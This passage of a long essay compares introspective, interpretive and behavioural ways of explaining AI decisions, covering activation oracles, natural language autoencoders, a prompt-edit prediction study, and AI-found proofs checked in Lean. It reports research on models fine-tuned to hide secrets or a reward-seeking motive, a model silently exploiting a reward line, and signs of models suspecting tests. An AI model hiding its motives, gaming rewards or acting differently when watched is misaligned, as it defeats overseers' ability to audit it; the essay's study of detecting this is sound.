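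These findings are more compatible than the titles suggest. In the study by Morris and colleagues, all the causes were labelled on the screen, and each was a sensible reason for choosing a home. In Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the cause was something like position on a table, which people don't usually consider a reason for buying stockings. A doctor can probably report that she gave weight to a patient's fever. She is less likely to know that the order in which she read the test results influenced her, and a patient's accent might affect her without her knowing it.

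### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such evidence to argue that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. The experiments on skin-cancer diagnosis found that kind of overestimate. As Hill sets out the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, nobody has grounds for demanding more of them.

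Morris's results cast some doubt on the first step, at least for decisions with a few visible factors. Hill does not dispute that step but attacks the second. He argues that two deciders may be equally opaque while one is far more dangerous. The hidden workings of human minds are fairly stable and much the same in everyone, because those minds developed slowly and in similar surroundings. Machines develop quickly, from very different data and with different goals. A radiologist may overlook a shadow on a lung, but she will not diagnose pneumonia from the lettering on the film, as a machine might. Hill's own example is more extreme. Some writers fear a machine that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official, however inscrutable, would do.

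Zerilli and colleagues also apply the argument to prejudice, answering worries about biased machines by saying that people are biased too. Hill replies that human prejudice takes familiar forms, whereas a machine's can take new forms that are harder to detect.

Hill shows that ignorance about machines is riskier than ignorance about people, but it doesn't follow that explanation is the only remedy. He concedes that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly, and people had watched it long enough to find it as predictable as themselves. In effect, he is saying that machines lack a long record, and London could agree. In practice, though, companies replace their models every few months, and each new model has to build a new record.

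Another reply is that people can be questioned and held to what they say. A recruiter who tells a candidate that she lacked experience will hear complaints if he then hires someone with less. Even if experience was not his real reason, he now has an incentive to make it one. There is some evidence that giving a reason has this effect. When Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces again, people tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions, and the resulting change in attitude lasted at least a week, particularly among those who had argued for the position they were told they had taken.

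Software that writes a justification for a separate black box has no such effect, since the black box goes on deciding as before. A language model's stated reason stays in its input for the rest of a conversation and may influence later answers there, but when another user asks the same question the next day, the model usually answers without that reason in its input. People do differ from current machines in this way, but the difference makes a person's stated reasons a better guide to their future decisions than to their past ones, and a rejected applicant wants to know about a past decision. As for responsibility, a court can make a manufacturer or a hospital pay for a machine's mistakes without anyone explaining them, as it does with other defective products.

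Every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, and this is the hardest difference to dismiss. Suppose a doctor and a program each misread 2% of scans. If two doctors' mistakes are independent, both will misread the same scan only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), so a second opinion catches nearly all errors. A second copy of the program catches none, so the figure stays at 2%. Doctors' mistakes are not really independent, because doctors attend the same schools and find the same scans difficult, but their mistakes are far from identical. Two systems with equally good records can therefore do very different amounts of harm once thousands of hospitals use them.

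Copying also has an advantage: once somebody has found the mistake, an update can correct it everywhere, which training can't do for a profession. In a passage that Hill quotes, Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software updates to the continuing education required of professionals. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and when every screen in a clinic shows the same wrong answer, the staff see no disagreement that would alert them to it. For second opinions, the clinic needs a person or a program trained on different data.

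## Whether looking inside tells more than watching behaviour

A clinic whose scan-reading program keeps making the same mistake could look for the cause by altering scans and seeing which alterations change the answer. If it had access to the network, it could also examine the activations while the program reads a scan. Supporters of the tracing view expect the activations to reveal more, because the causes of the answer are inside the network, while supporters of the counterfactual view think altering the scans is usually enough. Both accept interventions as evidence, whether a researcher swaps Texas for California inside a model or deletes a sentence from its prompt. They disagree about whether people can learn anything from activations that they couldn't learn more easily from inputs and outputs.

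Until recently, reading a model's activations took hours of work with features and graphs. Two newer tools produce plain sentences, which makes it easier to compare looking inside a model with watching its behaviour.

### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. A researcher runs the original model on a text, records its activations and inserts them into the copy's input, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. The copy does not receive the text itself. Its roughly one million training examples all had known answers. They consisted of questions about the instructions behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for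 the words just before or after the stretch of text whose activations were recorded.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models in which other researchers had planted secrets by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow task. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. But for one of the three kinds of secret they tested, the oracle did worse than having the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", which needs no access to activations.

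An oracle is a trained network too, so its answers also need checking. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrongly, and that it answers even when it has little to go on, because it was never trained to express doubt. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it worse. In their clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. (These secrets were easier to read than the earlier ones, probably because the fine-tuning consisted only of the word game.) Bersia and Gaintseva could still find the word in the failing oracles' own activations, so the information had reached the oracles but not their answers.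 An oracle may therefore report nothing suspicious even when there is something to find.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

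The score is the share of variation recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (error of always guessing the average)

Both errors are average squared distances from the true activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the share is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions read as English because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer when its output moved too far from that style. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

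The descriptions also contain many invented details. One, for a line of verse about a carrot, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. According to Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

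### From a rabbit to a mouse

Editing a description is a better test than reading it. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed each rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Opus's activations at the line break. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended its line on "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were garbled.

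In a stricter version of the test, the researchers replaced the activations outright with those rebuilt from the edited description. This failed to change Opus's rhyme, but it worked in the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. This edit changed only the words about reward, so it did not simply promote a particular answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report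 that it does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

### Which state it is and what it does

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does, and that reconstruction tests only the identification. They imagine a description that combines a list of apologetic words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately", with a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list to find the right numbers. If someone then replaced the claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt numbers. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out and still be wrong about what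 he did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. False claims close to the subject also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

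The reward experiment is the best reply to the objection. The researchers changed what the description implied about the model's situation, and the model's choices shifted in the direction a reader would have predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but argue that the evidence for the description came from the intervention. The model's answers confirmed the description, whereas the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading word that picked out the same numbers. They add that the state described might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or only a tendency towards certain answers, since the same edit could shift any of these.

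Šekrst and Geld are right about where the evidence comes from, but the autoencoder makes such evidence much easier to get, and they propose a routine check based on it. A researcher edits the part of a description that states a role. If the rebuilt activation does not change, the score did not support that part, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher uses the difference to alter the model and sees whether the model behaves as the description implies. Once the autoencoder exists, their check needs a change to a sentence, whereas the Dallas experiment needed a specially trained copy of the model and a person to interpret a graph.

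The check is hardest to use for the questions that matter most to Anthropic, such as whether Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated such a suspicion for 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, but for less than 1% of real conversations. On several other tests, making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the figure. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that registered only the prompts' artificial style would follow the same pattern. Suppressing the state would show whether it affects Claude's behaviour, but not whether "suspicion" is the right word for it.

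### Renaming two values in a program

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors compared these tools directly with the study of inputs and outputs. All four had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail. In their paper, *Would this change your answer?*, they judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on altered inputs. They test predictions because the true cause of a model's answer is usually unknown, so the explanation can't be checked against it directly.

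In the main example, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. One function in the script uses two values, named "max" and "min", to produce a random number. It picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then adds "min", so with the values 10 and 2 the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then said that the result lay between 2 and 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

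Further edits narrowed down the cause:

| What changed in the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| "max" and "min" became "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" became "a" | 17% |
| The names became "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The names became "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| The function appeared without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explained what the two values really did | 73% |

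Names that suggest limits cause the error, and the effect is strongest when both names are present. The surrounding script matters very little. A programmer who knows this can tell what to change and guess which other functions Gemma will misread. The table does not show how two names override arithmetic the model has just done correctly, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They use "explanation" to mean a testable claim about behaviour.

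Another of their cases resembles the experiment with the nylon stockings. The model Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought included a statement that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

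An automated procedure found these cases. It ran a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for surprising behaviour. Opus then tested possible causes by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. Each finished investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

### Three tools that did not help

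The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the edit had moved the rate by at most 15, and dropped the rest. Renaming "max" and "min" moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script moved it by about 6, so a claim about that edit would be false. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had thought each edit worth trying. The researchers also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, about half of them true.

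A separate model, the predictor, read the original exchange and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

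| Predictor | Exchange only | With oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, with more or fewer consultations, and after another model had tried overnight to improve how the predictor used each tool.

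The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". This raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the researchers found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6%).

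A description can be accurate about a topic and still mislead. In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel, because it had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing the default made the behaviour disappear. The descriptions at that point were full of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one. Without the descriptions, the predictor had identified the default and leaned towards the right answer.

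Šekrst and Geld's distinction fits this case well. The tool identified what the activations were about, but the prediction required knowing what had put the name there.

### Models that learn to predict themselves

The same experiments can also be used to train models. Karvonen and his co-authors showed a model one of its own past answers and a claim about an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. On new claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 from reading the exchange.

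The training also helped on questions with planted hints, although it had included none. In one test, a user described a quarrel and added an opinion about who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the verdict did depend on the opinion and in 9% of those where it did not. The larger model improved less, from identifying none of the cases in which the opinion had mattered to identifying 11%. The benefits of earlier training methods had mostly carried over only from one kind of hint to another.

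A model might predict its own behaviour by consulting its internal state, or it might just have learned from thousands of examples how it tends to behave. To find out which, Karvonen and his co-authors trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, though the researchers suggest that with more training data a model might gain an advantage in predicting itself. Guo and colleagues had found signs that a model uses some of the same internal information to answer and to explain, but on a much narrower task.

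The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in prose. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confidently worded, specific and often wrong.

### What would settle it

The study compared only some of the things one can do inside a network with some of those one can do outside it. The predictor could read activations but could not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This ruled out the kind of test that produced "Sacramento" in the Dallas example. All three tools read activations at particular points, but the link between a cause and its effect may lie in the parameters that connect them. The procedure searched for causes by editing prompts, so it collected the behaviours that prompt edits can explain.

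Such tools have done better with behaviour planted by fine-tuning. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide this motive. The auditor found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder. Karvonen and his co-authors think planted behaviour is easier to read because fine-tuning leaves behind concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, which an auditor can look for. In Gemma's case, the cause was already visible, and only its connection to the mistake was missing.

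Defenders of the tools can also argue that they are meant to suggest where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to look for faulty training examples. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Karvonen and his co-authors gave two older Claude models summaries of this behaviour and three others that the autoencoder had helped to explain. In every case, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the summaries, which may have made the guessing easier, and the guesses alone give no reason to prefer one to another. But if a model can guess this well from a summary, the tools need to help people choose between the guesses, and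 in the prediction test they did not.

At present, editing the prompt is therefore a better way than looking inside to find out why a system gave a particular answer, for someone who can rerun it. The case for looking inside depends on situations that are hard to stage, such as a model behaving differently when it is no longer being tested. Nobody can directly check the tools for looking inside in those situations, so their failure where they could be checked is a bad sign, though it doesn't prove they fail everywhere.

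Networks A and B show what a clear success would look like. Anyone who has read their parameters can predict that they give different answers when both inputs are 0.5, which nobody could tell from their answers to the four on-or-off inputs.

A comparable test for a large model would need two teams with the same time and money. One could edit prompts and rerun the model, and the other could also read and alter its activations. They would study surprising behaviour from ordinary use, chosen before anyone knew whether a prompt edit could explain it. Each team would then predict in writing what the model would do in situations unlike any the team had tried, and a third group would create those situations and check the predictions. If the team with access to the activations predicted clearly better across many behaviours, it would have learned something by looking inside that the other team had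 not learned by watching. If it did no better, even though it could alter the activations, rerunning the model would be a better use of money for people who want to know why it gave an answer.

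## Whether a checked proof is enough

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can find out whether a model's answer is right without looking inside the model or rerunning it. The check leaves their other questions open. In the autumn of 2026, two famous proofs found with AI passed computer checks although no one could yet fully explain them, and mathematicians disagreed about how much they had gained from the proofs.

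### What Lean checks

A formal proof is written in code so that a computer can check it. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Lean for the working mathematician* as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, and new proofs can build on them.

A theorem in Lean is a statement followed by a proof. For example, one theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Mathlib, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof starts from two even numbers, m = a + a and n = b + b, and gives a + b as the number that makes m + n even. Lean then checks that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), which follows from the rules of addition. If the proof gave a + b + 1 instead, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject it, however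 convincing its comments were.

An author can use any shortcut or AI model to find a proof, but Lean accepts the proof only after its kernel, a small part of the program, has checked a fully detailed version. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A user therefore doesn't have to trust the model or the company behind it, whereas Kasparov would have had to take IBM's word for the printouts. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean proof.

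The check shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that it means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean and leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will accept a proof that this version of the theorem is false.

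A model trained to produce code that compiles may well exploit such a slip. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run these tests systematically. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

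### OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can break down, for example by predicting an infinite speed. This is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens.

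The solution consisted of a 166-page paper and Lean code that compiled. The mathematicians NPR interviewed mostly believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the proof in the paper did not match the one Lean had checked. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

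The paper may also be right, but Lean checks only the code, so mathematicians would have to verify the paper in the ordinary way. The paper is much like a language model's self-explanation, because it accompanies a correct result but may not describe what makes the result correct. Mathematicians have an advantage over someone reading a self-explanation, since the code and the paper are both public and anyone with the patience can compare them.

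Later results came with even less to check. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Clay problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a 79-page paper with a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The Hindustan Times reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

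### Seventeen million lines

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns how primes become rarer among larger numbers. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

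Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to get through them. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, on four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
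- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Volunteers had put that statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, so nothing in the 17 million lines could change its meaning.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original could not affect.

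Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own checks of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems also cover Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, including checks by six kernels. At one line a minute, a person could read it in under eight months.

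There is thus very little doubt that the hypothesis is true. For the proof to be wrong, as Understanding AI notes, all the checkers would need to have unnoticed bugs at the same time. The Clay Institute's rules still require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president has said the rules date from before AI, and the institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

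On 29 November, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, said it had extended the method to further zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but takes three outside results as additional axioms. Lean cannot check that these axioms match the published theorems they are supposed to represent, so a person still has to.

### Proofs that explain

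"We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told the *New York Times*. He was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. Mathematicians had already built a large body of work on the assumption that it was true, and they hoped a proof would give them ideas they could use elsewhere.

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts that the proof broke the problem into thousands of cases, and a computer checked each one. A simpler computer-aided proof later led almost all mathematicians to accept the result, and by 2005 there was also a formal proof. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, wrote in *On Proof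 and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Checking thousands of cases did not explain why four colours are always enough.

In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), the philosopher Mark Steiner tried to say what such a proof lacks. He thought an explanatory proof shows how the theorem depends on a characteristic property of the object it is about, so that one can change the object and see how the result changes. One example is a proof that the square root of 2 cannot be written as a fraction. If it were a/b, with a and b whole numbers, then a² would equal 2b². Squaring a number doubles how many times 2 divides it, so 2 divides a² an even number of times. The extra 2 in 2b² makes the count there odd, so the two cannot be equal. The same argument works for 3, counting factors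 of 3. It fails for 4, whose square root is 2, because 4 adds two factors of 2 and the count stays even on both sides. A reader therefore learns which numbers have square roots that can be written as fractions, as well as that 2 is not one of them.

Steiner's account resembles Woodward's, with properties in place of causes. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that a proof is explanatory only as an answer to somebody's why-question. On their view, a computer's list of cases might satisfy someone who only wanted to know why no counterexample had turned up. That seems right, but most mathematicians ask the question Maynard was asking.

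Thurston cared less about individual proofs than about what other mathematicians could do with them. In the 1970s, he proved so many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that people began to leave the field, although interesting questions remained. He thought this was partly because his papers were hard for newcomers to learn from. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background, and many others joined in. Much of the unease over AI proofs comes from a similar worry about discouraging people. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it and doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

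### Why the Riemann Hypothesis is true

Mathematicians can already follow part of the answer. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would make the error in the count of primes up to x swing up and down by more than about the square root of x. So to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough to show that a suitable sum over primes never rises too high on average.

Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, sets out one version in six pages. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, she uses "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. For example, among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1, 7 is inert, but 5 is not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). She looks at the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on.

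According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), each value at j⁴ gets a weight of 4j³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so the sampled values represent all the numbers between them. If the resulting average up to T⁴ grows no faster than about T², the square root of T⁴, the Riemann hypothesis follows. A single misplaced zero would push the average above that limit.

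This part of the argument does what Steiner wanted, because a reader can imagine moving a zero and see what goes wrong. But Holtz does not prove the hard part, which is that the average stays below the limit. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, deals with a closely related bound. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof depends on no unproved assumptions, so these hypotheses are gaps only in what a person can learn from the guide.

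People can describe the central idea behind the bound only in outline. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein explains the core argument in 15 steps, and it involves objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Whole numbers show how these two properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 7⁵ is either zero or at least 16,807 in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero. The proof builds its objects with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and it adapts methods from the Weil conjectures, a related problem solved by 1974.

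By early December, these were the main texts available:

| Text | Length | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Nothing in the logic, but far too long to read |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Nothing in the logic, but still code |
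| Two AI-assisted write-ups reported by Root.cz | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | No complete independent review by people |
| Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | The main bound |

Some of the texts are readable and others are certified, but none is both. AI helped write most of the readable ones (including Holtz's note, according to MeteoWeb), so they need the kind of comparison that Hansen's team made for Navier–Stokes.

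The gap may close quickly. Alpöge wrote that his code was "full of garbage" and that most of the argument would probably turn out to be unnecessary. Sernau's version is less than half a percent as long, which suggests Alpöge was right about much of it. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that a network's skill at recognising objects could not be compressed into anything a person could read, but a proof that a network helped to write could evidently be shortened a great deal, although nobody knows how much shorter it can get.

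### How Claude found the proof

News coverage often conflates why the theorem is true with how Claude found the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, for example, says that we know neither the "hows" nor the "whys" of the hypothesis. Why the theorem is true is a question about numbers, which a good textbook could answer without mentioning Claude. But even a perfect textbook wouldn't explain how Claude found the proof, because that question is about the model and the person working with it.

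People have always been able to check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Henri Poincaré recalled that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, and that nothing in his previous thoughts had prepared him for it. Mathematicians learned the theory without ever finding out what had produced the idea.

For the Riemann proof, the best evidence about the second question is Alpöge's account. He and an internal version of Claude worked from 6 October to 16 November. He chose the approach, steering towards a simpler problem he already understood, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with suggesting that the chain of theta lifts should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand links.

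His account describes who contributed what, but it doesn't explain how Claude arrived at √X. Claude might have reasoned its way there, tried many lengths, or recognised a resemblance to something in its training data. Alpöge also relied on Claude for the timeline of the work, and warned that his summary of the parts he knew least "might make zero sense". Such a timeline is a post hoc explanation, which a model can compile from old messages without any record of what caused each idea. The messages themselves should be better evidence, because Jia and Mu found that models depend on their written working most when problems are hard, and this problem is among the hardest.

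Even less is known about OpenAI's solution. A person reading one token per second would need more than 4,000 years to read the 130 billion tokens. OpenAI said it started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems. Buckmaster, who had been using OpenAI's chatbot in his work on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, told NPR he believed the company or its agents knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Whether it used them does not change the result of the Lean check, but it matters a great deal for deciding who deserves credit and whether the model found the approach by itself.

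### Whether Alpöge should have waited

Brian Conrad of Stanford University told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal also thought Alpöge should have prepared an understandable account before releasing the proof. Traditionally, an author who publishes a proof can answer questions about it. If he can't, he gets the fame while other people have to work to understand the proof.

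Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog, Persiflage. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In his view, Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that is no longer the case. He wrote that "now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a library and takes it off the shelf, but conceded in a footnote that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

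Requiring one person to understand a whole proof was already a high standard. Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Someone can still explain each part of those papers, but at first nobody could explain some of Claude's steps.

What happened over the next twelve days mostly supports Calegari's view. Once the code was public, other people shortened it, wrote guides to it and isolated a part that fits in six pages, probably much faster than Alpöge could have done alone. Conrad's objection is stronger when applied to future releases. If companies release results faster than anyone can digest them, most will not attract this much attention, and few people would volunteer to make a paper readable when it is one of hundreds.

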